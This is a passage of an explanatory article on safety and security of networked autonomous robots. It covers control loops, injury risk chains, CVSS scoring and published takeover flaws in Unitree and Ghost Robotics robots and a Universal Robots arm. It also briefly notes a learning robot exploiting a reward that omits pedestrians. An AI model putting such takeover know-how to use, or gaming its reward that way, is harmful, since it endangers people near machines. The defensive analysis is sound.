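# Safety engineering for networked robots and other machines that act without human supervision

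## What changes when networked software can move, carry its own power and reprogram itself

An autonomous machine is a physical device that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts for some period without a person approving each action. Examples include driverless taxis, warehouse carriers, delivery robots, drones, robot lawnmowers and factory arms that use a camera to pick parts out of a bin. An arm that repeats one taught movement behind a fence barely fits the definition because it has nothing to decide. Safety engineering is the older discipline of keeping machinery from injuring people. Engineers list the ways a machine could hurt someone, then add limits, guards and automatic stops until the remaining risk is acceptable. The discipline developed around machines that stood still, drew power through a cable, ran the same program every day and had an operator within reach.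 A networked autonomous machine can differ from them in all four respects.

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the gradual change in how robots are controlled into four stages. In the 1980s and 1990s, industrial arms followed fixed trajectories under rules that engineers wrote by hand. Their behaviour was narrow but predictable enough to check systematically. Machine learning was then used for individual components, such as object recognition, within control systems that engineers still designed. In the 2010s, learned policies began to turn sensor readings directly into movements. Since about 2020, some machines have also used large language and image models to plan whole tasks from instructions in ordinary language.

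Robot counts usually come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, with over 600,000 installed that year and 655,000 installations forecast for 2026. IFR uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition, which covers any reprogrammable manipulator with three or more axes. The total therefore includes fenced arms that repeat one movement as well as camera-guided arms, so 5 million is only an upper limit on the number of autonomous industrial robots.

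The figures for robots outside factories are for sales and don't show how many machines are still running. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics, and almost 34.2 million consumer robots. Sales of full-size humanoids came to about 7,000. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, which IFR does not scale up to the whole industry, and the release gives no separate figure for driverless cars or drones. The most common machine is therefore probably a small household device whose owner won't read a risk assessment. There are far fewer of the heavier machines that share pavements and warehouse aisles with people.

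### Once round the loop

A wheeled delivery robot is carrying groceries along a pavement. It senses its surroundings with cameras and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Software combines these readings with wheel rotation and satellite positioning to estimate where the robot is, where a pedestrian is and where she will be in a second or two. A planner picks a path past her, a controller turns the path into wheel speeds, and the motor electronics turn the wheel speeds into current. As the robot rolls forward, it changes the scene by moving to a new position and causing the pedestrian to step aside. The sensors then take new readings and the cycle repeats. At ten cycles a second and a speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot moves 15 centimetres in each cycle.

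A robot's control loop normally makes errors smaller each time it repeats. If a wheel slips and the robot drifts left, the next sensor reading shows the drift and the controller steers back. This works only if the reading is right. If a knock has turned the camera a few degrees out of line, the same correction steers the robot towards the kerb, and no component registers a fault. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned control, describes the result as a coherent but false state, in which every action follows logically inside the control software but is unsafe in the street.

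Ma and colleagues add that the parts of such a system rarely pass on how uncertain their outputs are. A detector with only weak evidence of a pedestrian may send the planner a simple yes or no, so the robot continues at full speed when it should slow down and look again. They also stress that the same command can have very different outcomes. "Forward at one metre per second" is harmless on dry, level paving but makes a robot with a heavy load slide on a wet ramp. They conclude that checking an action once, before execution, is fundamentally insufficient. This is true of any check that approves an action by its description alone, but it is a little too strong as a general claim, since a speed cap low enough for the wet ramp also works on dry paving, though it makes the robot slow.

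### Four layers of parts

Feng and colleagues sort the parts of such a machine into four layers as an aid to analysis, not as the only correct division.

- The physical interaction layer holds the sensors, motors, brakes and battery. The lidar belongs here, and a typical failure is a stray reflection that registers as an obstacle where there is none.
- The system and middleware layer holds the operating system, the device drivers and the middleware, which is the software that carries messages between programs on the robot. If the middleware does not check where a message comes from, a program with no business steering can issue a wheel-speed command and the motors will carry it out.
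- The algorithm and decision layer holds perception, planning and control. A pedestrian detector may miss someone who is crouching to tie a shoe, and the planner then draws a path straight through her.
- The cloud, edge and data layer holds whatever connects the robot to its maker: training data, maps, remote diagnostics and the update service, partly in distant data centres and partly on computers near the machine (the "edge"). One bad update here can reach every robot that the maker has sold.

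A simpler diagram showing only perception, planning and control would omit the last layer, which is the only part of the system that affects thousands of machines at once.

The layers are most useful for tracing a failure from one to the next. A robot can do something dangerous even when each layer passes its own tests. Suppose that the middleware delivers the pedestrian's position 200 milliseconds late. The message is well formed, the detector was accurate and the planner calculated correctly, but at 1.5 metres per second the robot is 30 centimetres from its calculated position. Feng and colleagues cite experiments in which small delays of this kind pushed a machine off course without triggering its fail-safe.

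### The server that takes the order and the robot that brings it

Engineers working on servers developed much of today's practice for handling software failure. The table compares a web server that takes a grocery order with the robot that delivers it.

| | Web server | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| What an error releases | Wrong data, leaked data, a lost order | Moving mass, with a battery behind it |
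| Whether anyone can undo it | Often, from a backup, though leaked data stays leaked | A spilled load, yes; a broken hip, no |
| How fast a person must react | Usually minutes to hours | About a second: at 1.5 m/s the robot covers two metres in 1.3 s |
| Who is exposed without having agreed | People whose details a customer typed in | Anyone on the pavement |
| What switching off does | The service stops and the stored data waits | The motors stop; the robot may roll, drop its load or block a crossing |

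NIST, the US standards institute, published a longer comparison of this sort in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology means computers that control physical processes, chiefly in factories and utilities. According to the guide, office systems can tolerate some delay and can be rebooted to fix a problem, and the main concern is data. In a plant, delays and reboots may be unacceptable, and human safety comes first.

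A delivery robot can hurt people, as plant equipment can, but its maker updates it over the air, like a phone. In its guide for plants, NIST advises both the vendor and the user to test each update thoroughly, and the owner to schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. A company that patches thousands of robots overnight cannot follow that advice as written. But waiting leaves a known weakness open, and NIST counts unpatched software among the greatest vulnerabilities a system can have in the same guide. For each update, the maker has to weigh the risk of patching without full testing against the risk of delay, and the usual practices for plants and phones don't settle the choice.

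### Power that travels with the machine

American workplace rules show how much older safety practice relied on the power cable. Before servicing a machine, a worker must normally disconnect it from its energy supply and lock the switch, which is called lockout. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration exempts equipment with a cord and plug if unplugging it removes the danger of an unexpected start and the person doing the work has sole control of the plug, as it confirmed in a letter interpreting the rule (OSHA, 2012). Berkeley Lab, a US research laboratory, lists a bandsaw, a welder and a benchtop instrument as examples that qualify because none of them stores energy.

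A battery robot fails that test because it still has hours of energy on board after it leaves its charger. The full lockout rule covers energy inside the machine, as the law firm Jackson Lewis notes. It does not count push buttons or selector switches as a means of isolation, although OSHA has since recognised that newer control-circuit devices may be at least as safe. A technician can therefore still follow a lawful procedure by finding the battery disconnect and locking it. A pedestrian whose foot is under a wheel has no plug to pull and probably doesn't know where the switch is.

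A robot that weighs 60 kilograms when loaded and moves at 1.5 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 60 × 1.5², or about 68 joules. A modest 500-watt-hour battery holds 1.8 million joules, some 27,000 times as much. Brakes can absorb the 68 joules in a short distance, but the battery can set the robot moving again unless it is disconnected from the motors. If only a software command can disconnect it, faulty or hijacked software also controls the off switch. Feng and colleagues therefore want stopping functions that still work when the main control computer is compromised.

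Cutting a robot's power does not always make it safe. A gripper that needs current to hold will drop what it carries, and a two-legged robot will fall over.

### Four meanings of "reprogram itself"

The phrase "reprogram itself" covers learning in use, remote updates, plans from a language model and control code written by AI. These differ in what changes and in whether anyone has a chance to inspect the change before the machine acts on it.

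Learning in use means that the machine adjusts its own model from experience while it works. European machinery law calls behaviour that changes through machine learning "self-evolving behaviour". Two robots that were identical when they left the factory can behave differently within weeks, without any change in version number. Feng and colleagues list two typical problems with learning from trial and reward: the machine may try something dangerous to find out what happens, and the reward may omit something that matters. A delivery robot rewarded only for punctuality could learn to squeeze past people. Learning in simulation before delivery is different, though the two are easily confused. The trade outlet All About Industries, reporting on IFR's forecasts, mentions robots that learn tasks independently with the help of simulated data. If such training ends before shipment, the maker can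 test the finished result.

In a remote update, the maker replaces the robot's software or trained model over the network. Engineers can test the new version first, which is an advantage over letting the robot learn in use, but any mistake they miss reaches every updated robot at once. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) lists the update channel among intruders' likely targets, along with credentials and cloud services.

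When a language model plans a machine's actions, it composes a new sequence of steps for each request, so the machine's behaviour can change without any change to a stored program. Feng and colleagues give the example of the instruction "clean the spill", which nobody can carry out safely without first working out what has spilled. A filter for harmful language lets this instruction through because its words are harmless. Ma and colleagues point out that a plan can match its instruction perfectly and still ignore force, friction and timing, since language leaves these out. Even if a manufacturer freezes the model and rules out learning in use, the machine will still carry out plans that no tester has seen.

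Finally, an AI system may write the control code. If it does this at an engineer's desk, colleagues can review the code and run it on a test track, and the risk resembles that of any other new software. Code written on the robot in the middle of a job gets its first trial next to people. One defence in Feng and colleagues' survey is to run such code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can access. This works well for protecting files and networks but less well for protecting pedestrians, because the code has to control the wheels to be useful, and a permitted wheel command can still be unsafe.

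IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) acknowledges that AI-based autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight more complex. This admission carries some weight because the IFR represents manufacturers. A separate hard problem is that an approval can remain in force after the tested software has changed.

### The missing operator

Older designs relied on somebody nearby to hear a grinding noise or see an arm swing too wide and press the emergency stop. NIST still treats the response to people in an emergency as critical in a plant, and warns that access controls should not interfere with it. Safety engineers distinguish the emergency stop, which a person operates, from protective devices, which act automatically when a sensor reading crosses a limit. Without an operator, the emergency stop is useful only if a stranger finds it. The automatic protections then have to do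 the operator's job too, including noticing problems that no sensor was installed to detect, such as a robot that has started taking corners oddly.

Chemical plants and refineries already use automatic protection that works without a human. NIST describes their safety instrumented systems, in which separate sensors, logic and actuators bring a process to a safe state when it passes a set threshold, often independently of the main control system. These systems suit a plant because engineers can define the danger as a gauge reading and know the safe state in advance. For a driverless car, however, no gauge measures whether a child is about to run out from behind a van, and stopping in the middle of a road may be worse than driving on.

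Remote supervision fills part of the gap and is more common than the word "autonomous" suggests. IFR reports that current uses of humanoids often need a human teleoperator. A good safety record under teleoperation is weak evidence that the same machine would be safe working alone. Remote supervision also depends on the network link, so a dead spot or an intruder can cut it off when the robot most needs it.

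### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage, whatever the cause, while security is protection of a system against deliberate unauthorised access or manipulation. Feng and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally separated the two by cause, assigning random faults to safety and attacks to security, and that Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both. They define safety more broadly, as a machine staying controllable, interpretable, recoverable and aligned with what people intend. These aims are sensible, but a slow, soft, light robot could be uninterpretable and never injure anyone, so the narrower definition keeps attention on injury.

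Many events involve only safety or only security. A seized wheel bearing is a safety problem, and copying the robot's camera footage is a security breach that injures nobody. A false lidar reading can be both. Suppose the lidar registers an obstacle that does not exist, the robot brakes hard, and a cyclist close behind runs into it. The cause may be a reflection from a shop window or a laser that someone aimed at the sensor. The cyclist's injury and the sequence of failures inside the machine are the same in either case.

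Whether a failure is accidental or deliberate still matters to engineers, because it changes how they calculate the risk. Suppose a robot has two different sensors, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of missing a pedestrian in a given encounter. If failures from weather and wear are independent, both sensors will miss a pedestrian on average once in a hundred million encounters. That figure doesn't apply to an attacker who can deceive both sensors at once and choose when to do it.

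Safety and security measures can also undermine each other. Encryption and identity checks take time, and Feng and colleagues warn that in real-time control the delay can itself be dangerous. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Safety features can also weaken security, as when a wireless emergency stop adds a radio channel into the machine. The safety systems of industrial plants used to be physically separate from the other controls, with no connection between them, but NIST records that some modern ones exchange data with the systems they are meant to override.

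## How interference with a machine leads, or does not lead, to physical harm

Interference is unauthorised access to a machine, or disruption or manipulation of it, whether or not anyone is hurt. Physical harm is injury to a person. Interference normally leads to physical harm only through a chain of events. An intruder gains access to the machine, takes control of its movement, and makes it move dangerously while a person is within reach. The remaining protections then fail, and contact with the machine injures the person. Engineers can break this chain at any step, so an intruder can take complete control of a robot without putting anyone in danger.

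### From access to injury

Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs the company's factory robot arms. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.) In versions before 5.25.1, anyone who could reach a network service called the Dashboard Server could run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. People work beside these collaborative robots, often without a fence.

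An attacker can access such an arm only if the owner has switched on the Dashboard Server and the attacker has a network route to it. Universal Robots does not intend its arms to be directly accessible from the internet, and a company firewall typically blocks such connections, which leaves the factory's own network as the remaining route. TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* points out that an infected workstation on the same factory floor could easily reach the arm if nobody has divided the network into separate parts. The owner can prevent such an attack by installing the update, turning the service off, or accepting connections only from trusted computers.

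An intruder who can run commands on a robot's computer does not necessarily control its movement. On some machines, a separate processor drives the motors and accepts only commands within fixed limits, or a person has to hold down a switch before anything moves. Universal Robots warns of "compromise of the controller" and describes the effects as loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, without discussing movement or injury. A factory owner should still assume that an intruder who has taken over the controller can move the arm.

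Whether a movement is hazardous depends on speed, force and what the machine is holding. An arm that slowly places foam blocks in a box can do little damage even if an attacker controls it, but the same arm could do a lot if it held a blade. Speed and force limits that software cannot raise can stop interference from leading to physical harm.

A fence keeps people out of a robot's reach, which stops interference with the robot from leading to injury. *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026), an article from the organisers of the Hannover Messe industrial fair, calls the old fenced cell reassuring and argues that safety measures alone are no longer enough. Collaborative arms largely lack this protection because they are meant to work beside people, so their owners depend more heavily on the other safeguards.

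The remaining protections include a scanner that stops the arm when someone leans in, and the worker's chance to step back. The scanner helps only if it can still stop the arm when the intruder controls the robot's main computer.

Even when all of this fails, contact does not always injure people. A robot arm may push a free hand aside but crush one that it traps against a table. Designers can leave enough space around the arm to prevent trapping, and give a trapped person a way to push the arm back when it has no power.

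### Multiplying the links

Giving each link a probability and multiplying them can mislead. The figures below are invented and cover one robot arm at a packing bench over one year. The middle column is for an intruder who wants something else, such as production data, and sometimes disturbs the arm by accident. The right-hand column is for an intruder who wants to hurt someone and can watch through the arm's camera.

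| Link (all figures invented) | Accidental disturbance | Attacker chooses the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access during the year | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Access gives authority over movement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A hazardous movement follows | 0.2 | 1 |
| A person is within reach | 0.1 | 1 |
| The remaining protections fail | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| The contact injures | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Product** | **1 in 1,000,000** | **1 in 400** |

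The multiplication is correct in both columns, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A happens. The mistake is to use a figure from ordinary operation for P(B | A). A worker may stand at the bench for a tenth of the day, but if the attacker waits for her, the probability that she is there when the arm swings is close to 1. Likewise, the 0.01 for the protections comes from wear and random faults, whereas the 0.5 in the right-hand column reflects doubt about whether an intruder can change the safety settings from inside the controller.

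Suppose instead that the protection is a scanner with its own wiring, which the intruder can't alter. Putting 0.01 back in the right-hand column gives 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 400. This is too optimistic if the attacker can try again. A scanner that misses one approach in 100 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing at least one of 100 approaches. A stop that stays locked until somebody walks over and resets it prevents most of those extra attempts.

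If only one in a thousand intruders wants to injure a stranger, the 1 in 400 becomes 1 in 400,000, which is still two and a half times the accidental risk. With these figures, a very small group of malicious intruders would account for most of the danger. Nobody has good enough data to estimate the real proportion, which is the main reason to distrust any single figure for the risk of injury from hacking.

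The 0.02 for access is no more stable than the other figures. When someone publishes a software flaw, it rises in the same week for every arm running the affected version, whereas mechanical faults are spread over years.

### Four different cases

*Interference without injury* covers most of what security teams deal with, from stolen camera footage to a robot that won't start. It can also include physical destruction. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, attacked the industrial controllers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It destroyed equipment by driving centrifuges at damaging speeds while sending the operators recordings of normal readings. There are no confirmed reports that it injured anyone. The attackers had access, authority and a hazardous movement, but the chain lacked a person within reach because centrifuges spin without a worker beside each one.

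*Injury without interference* comes from malfunction or poor design, which better passwords would not prevent. Ma and colleagues mention fatal collisions after driverless systems misclassified pedestrians or failed to detect obstacles. They also describe robot arms that misread instructions such as "move quickly" and used too much force, damaging equipment and nearly injuring people. Another example is the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

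*Harm by an authorised user* doesn't require a break-in. In July 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive placed on a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot. The robot was not autonomous and did what its operators told it, but the same reasoning applies to an armed drone that selects its own route to a target. Access control keeps outsiders from using such a machine, but it doesn't determine who may order it to use force, or against whom. The case of a warehouse employee who uses a valid login to drive a carrier at a colleague is closer to interference, because he has permission to use the machine but not for that purpose. Built-in limits on speed and force restrict him as they would an intruder, unless his login lets him change them.

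*Interference that only disables a protection* is the hardest to notice, because the machine's movements don't change. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia planted malicious software, later named Triton, in the controllers of the plant's automatic shutdown system (its safety instrumented system). During the attack, some controllers detected a fault in their own program and shut the process down, which led investigators to the intrusion. There was no explosion and no known injury.

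If the intruders had disabled the controllers without causing that fault, the plant could have kept running normally with no protection. Harm would then have required a second event, such as a stuck valve. As an invented example, if a dangerous rise in pressure happens once in ten years and the safety system fails on one such occasion in a thousand, the plant has an accident about once in 10,000 years. With the safety system disabled, it has one about every ten years. An attacker who also controls the ordinary equipment can cause the second event rather than wait for it.

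SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots* reports that researchers at the security company IOActive remotely changed the safety settings of a collaborative arm. They had earlier found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in robots from six manufacturers. The demonstration shows that an attacker can remove a protection, but not how often this happens. After such a change, an arm could continue to pack boxes correctly, and a worker would have no reason to suspect anything until she leaned in and it failed to stop. Regular testing can limit how long the fault goes unnoticed. If somebody pushes a dummy hand into the field of the arm's safety scanner at the start of each shift, a disabled scanner will be missed for one shift at most.

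### Injury from a machine that stops

An intruder can also cause physical harm by stopping a machine. A delivery robot stopped across the entrance to a hospital may delay an ambulance by several minutes. If a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein is stopped, the patient may deteriorate. Neither case involves a hazardous movement. The patient is already in danger from something else, and the stopped machine either no longer controls that danger or delays treatment.

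The remaining protections are also different: a second entrance, a spare pump with its own battery, an alarm that still sounds when the pump's main computer has crashed, and a nurse close enough to hear it. Speed and force limits do not help, and a protective stop, the standard response to a hazardous movement, produces the condition the attacker wants.

Responses to an attack can also cause physical harm. A hospital that discovers an intruder on its network may want to disconnect every machine at once, including some that patients depend on. *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) notice on the PolyScope flaw, reminds organisations to analyse the impact and assess the risk before they deploy defensive measures. This may take a few minutes for a packing arm, but a hospital with a fleet of drug pumps needs to have decided beforehand which machines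 can go offline and what will replace them.

It is also hard to prove that a delay caused an injury. Investigators can often match a broken wrist to the robot arm that struck it, but when a patient dies after an ambulance arrives late, they have to judge whether she would have lived if it had arrived on time. Injuries from loss of service are therefore likely to be missing from any count of people hurt by hacked machines.

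### What 9.8 out of 10 measures

Universal Robots gives the PolyScope flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 9.3 under version 4.0. Scores of 9.0 or higher count as critical, but they don't measure danger to people.

FIRST, a US-based non-profit organisation that supports computer-security response teams, owns the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. In version 4.0 (2023), an analyst first rates how easy the attack is, based on whether the attacker can come in over a network and whether he needs a login, a special condition or an unwitting user. The analyst then rates the effect on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system and of any other systems that depend on it. In the PolyScope case, every one of these ratings is at its worst value for the robot itself.

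FIRST turned ratings into numbers by grouping about 15 million possible combinations into 270 sets, asking experts to compare the sets by severity, and spreading the resulting order over the scale. A score of 9.3 is therefore a position in a ranking, not a probability, and it doesn't mean a flaw is three times as bad as one that scores 3.1.

The published score is also pessimistic by design. FIRST requires analysts who have no reliable information about attacks to assume that attacks are already under way. If an attack works only with a certain setting, analysts assume that setting, so the score is no lower even though many factories may have the Dashboard Server switched off. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* notes that only 3 to 5% of catalogued flaws have known exploits (working methods of attack). This pessimism is reasonable for a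 manufacturer that doesn't know how its customers have set up their machines, and FIRST expects the customers to adjust the score. In the guide's example, which has the same ratings as the PolyScope flaw, a firewall lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.7. Three further precautions, and evidence that only demonstration code exists, lower it to 6.4.

Version 4.0 added two ways to record danger to people. The supplier of the score can attach a Safety rating, and the customer can enter a Safety value for the machine's actual surroundings. Both use the injury categories of IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic protections:

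- *Negligible* means minor injuries at worst.
- *Marginal* means major injuries to one or more people.
- *Critical* means the loss of a single life.
- *Catastrophic* means multiple loss of life.

The supplier's rating has only two substantive values. "Negligible" matches the standard's lowest category, and "Present" covers the other three, so the rating doesn't distinguish a shattered elbow from an explosion that kills everyone on a shift. The rating is optional and never changes the score. FIRST warns that a missing rating does not mean there is no danger.

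The customer's Safety value changes the score. It applies when an attack could predictably cause at least a major injury, through either false data or loss of service, so a stopped drug pump qualifies. But the scale ends at 10 and the PolyScope flaw already scores 9.3, so the scores for an arm in a locked cage and an arm beside a worker can differ by at most 0.7 because of safety, about as much as a firewall changes the score. The version 4.0 ratings in CISA's notice include no Safety value and list no effect on anything beyond the robot itself. FIRST's own specification lists "life or property threatened" among the factors outside the scope of CVSS. That seems inconsistent with the new Safety values, but it accurately describes the published score.

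The two fields also define "severity" differently. A machinery engineer rates how bad the injury could be, and separately considers how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. CVSS includes the ease of the attack in its severity score. A flaw in a small robot vacuum that could at worst bruise someone's ankle could therefore score 9.8, while a flaw in an industrial press that could kill someone could score 5 because it is very hard to exploit.

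CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, comes closer to the engineer's approach. Its *Safety Impact* grades harm on a finer scale than the CVSS rating does, and CERT/CC combines that grade with the effect on an organisation's mission to judge the overall human impact. An organisation that ranks its repairs this way can fix the press before the vacuum.

Two other published ratings concern attacks rather than injuries. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, records a CISA triage that lists no known exploitation of the PolyScope flaw but rates it as automatable, meaning an attacker could reliably automate the attack across many targets. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) lists a score of 0.0183 from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone somewhere will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

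| Measure | PolyScope flaw | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 base score | 9.8 of 10 | Whether anyone attacks, and whether a person is near |
| CVSS 4.0 base score | 9.3 of 10 | The same |
| CISA's triage | No known exploitation; automatable; total technical impact | What the attacker does with the arm |
| EPSS | 1.8% | Which factory, and with what result |
| IEC 61508 injury category | None in the maker's or CISA's notice | How likely the injury is |

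Of these measures, only EPSS is a probability, and it covers only the first step toward an injury. A factory owner who wants to know the chance of an injury has to estimate the later steps from what they know about the arm, its tool, the bench and the people who work there. The high score is still a good reason to install the update promptly, since patching blocks the first step and doesn't require estimating the others.

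### The record of injuries

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case, as of October 2026, of a hacked robot injuring anyone.

The PolyScope flaw is not a documented case of physical harm. Universal Robots said on 11 May 2026, and CISA on 14 May, that CISA had received no reports of public exploitation. A TechRadar headline described robots as "targeted by malware", but the article beneath it repeats the same statement. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026), a security company's database entry last updated on 31 May, does list the flaw as confirmed to be exploited in the wild. An attack in the second half of May could explain the difference, but the claim is uncorroborated. Even this entry mentions physical harm only as a possible consequence.

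On one view, this record means that deliberate physical attacks through robots are rare and will stay so. Most intruders want money or information, and they can get both without moving the robot. Someone who wants to hurt a particular person has simpler means than finding a flaw in a nearby robot. Injuring a worker is also more likely to attract the police than copying production data. Researchers have demonstrated attacks for two decades without a confirmed victim, which is some evidence for this view.

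Few people are in a position to notice when an attack on a machine causes an injury. Public catalogues such as the Robot Vulnerability Database list flaws, not injuries. An inspector investigating a crushed hand will look at the guard and the scanner, but may lack the logs and training needed to detect an intruder. A competent attacker can also make the injury look like the result of an ordinary fault.

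A year without a confirmed injury from interference is weaker evidence of safety if investigators miss cases. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, its rate is below 3/*n* with about 95% confidence. The International Federation of Robotics counts 5 million industrial robots, so a year without a single case would put the rate below 3 injuries a year worldwide, provided that investigators recognised every case. If they recognised only one in a hundred, an invented figure, the same record would be compatible with as many as 300 injuries. The method also treats the robots as independent, which they are not when thousands share the same flaw.

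One in a hundred is probably too pessimistic for deaths and amputations, because many countries investigate these seriously. Attackers who wanted to frighten or extort people would also have a reason to announce themselves. The figure may be about right for bruises and near misses. Most plausibly, deliberate serious injuries through hacked robots have been very rare or have not happened, and minor ones could have escaped notice.

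The past record is a weaker guide to the coming years. For most of the period it covers, robots stood behind fences on their own networks, and an intruder who reached one would usually have found nobody beside it. Collaborative arms, delivery robots and household machines remove the fence and add a network connection, so more intrusions will happen with a person within reach. Injuries could rise even if attackers' motives stay the same, because someone who only wants to steal data or demand a ransom can still set off a movement by accident.

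## How outsiders gain control of one machine or a whole fleet

An outsider can reach a connected machine through its short-range radio, the local network, the owner's phone app, the maker's cloud service, the update channel or a supplier's software. Attacks by radio or local network usually require the intruder to be nearby or already on the building's network. A weakness in the cloud service, the update channel or a shared component can expose a whole fleet of machines that share software, keys, cloud services or updates. Most of the design errors are simple. A robot or server carries out a command without checking who sent it, or checks who sent it but not whether they have any right to the machine.

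### Short-range radio

To connect a new robot to Wi-Fi, the owner has to give it the network's name and password. Many makers have the owner's phone send these over Bluetooth Low Energy, a radio link that typically reaches some tens of metres. The robot therefore has to accept messages from a phone it has never connected to before, and the designer has to find a way to tell the owner's phone from any other phone in range.

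Unitree, a Chinese maker of four-legged and humanoid robots, encrypted these messages but built the same keys into every robot. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the resulting flaw, UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that it affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Makris had published the keys that July, and anyone who had them could pass as an authorised user. The setup software also did not separate the text it received from commands, so an intruder could run commands with full administrator rights.

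The usual defence is a unique key for each device, which the maker creates in the factory and stores in a chip that doesn't release it. Dismantling one robot then gives access to that robot only. The maker can also require the owner to press a button on the machine before it accepts new settings, which keeps out someone across the street but not someone left alone with the robot for a minute. Even with both measures, Unitree would still have had to fix how its software handled the setup text, so that it treated whatever it received as data and never as a command.

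The four models have very different bodies but the same flaw. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, this is because all Unitree models use firmware (a device's built-in software) derived from one codebase. Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could search for others in Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. Their published demonstration only rebooted a robot, so this spread was still a prediction in 2025.

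IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree stopped answering the researchers in July 2025, then announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes and would deliver them soon. In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to put the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. He added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Ordinary owners can't do that, so such advice is a poor substitute for a secure design.

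### The local network

Designers often assume that anything on a robot's network belongs to the robot, so they don't check who sent a message. *CVE-2026-27509*, an entry from Croatia's computer emergency team, CERT.hr, describes this error in several versions of the Go2's firmware. Anyone on the same network could store a program on the robot without logging in. The program ran with full rights when somebody pressed a certain button on the hand controller, and it survived a restart. Exploiting the PolyScope flaw in factory arms also required network access but no login.

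Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 is a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory published on 27 July, describes a control page that required no login. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it, change its sensor settings and operate its emergency stop. A modified copy of the app could also join a session unnoticed while the operator was working. The link between operator and robot had no cryptographic protection, so an attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

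The lockout matters most for safety. An operator who sees the robot walking towards somebody would normally stop it with the tablet, but the attacker can take over the steering and block the tablet at the same time. A stop button with its own radio link would still work, provided the robot responds to it without relying on the same control software.

INCIBE recorded no exploitation of these flaws and listed no solution. An earlier INCIBE advisory with the same title, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), reported an unprotected control link in an older version. Attackers could imitate the control tablet over Wi-Fi or the mobile phone network and gain full control of the robot. INCIBE listed no solution for that flaw either. The advisories cover different versions, so an intruder can't necessarily combine their flaws, but both describe a robot that accepts commands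 without verifying who sent them.

The defence is to make every command carry cryptographic proof of its sender, and to put robots on a separate part of the network that an infected office computer can't reach. Separation alone is fragile because local networks are often more exposed to the internet than their owners think. Chen, Der and colleagues scanned all of IPv4, the older and still common system of internet addresses, for machines running the Robot Operating System, a widely used open-source framework. They found some that anyone on the internet could reach.

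### The phone app

A phone app is convenient for steering a robot, but the app's maker has no control over the phone. The phone's owner, or anyone with a copy of the app, can read its contents and change them. It is therefore a mistake to store secrets in the app or to let the robot accept whatever the app sends without checking it.

INCIBE found that the older Vision 60 app contained login details for the robot's Wi-Fi and its computer. Encrypting these details did little to protect them, because the app must be able to decrypt them. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a different error in the Go2. The Go2's app stores ready-made actions that an owner can assemble into a routine. The robot trusted those stored actions, so someone who altered them on the phone could run their own code on the robot.

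A safer design assumes that an unauthorized person may be using the app. The robot itself checks every request against a list of what an ordinary user may do, and the app holds only a temporary pass that the maker can cancel. This doesn't help when a thief has the owner's unlocked phone, so riskier actions, such as installing software, can also require pressing a button on the robot.

### The cloud account

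Before a cloud service passes on a command, it has to check that the sender is a genuine user (authentication) and that this user may control this particular machine (authorisation). In the cases below, the maker usually got authentication roughly right but neglected authorisation.

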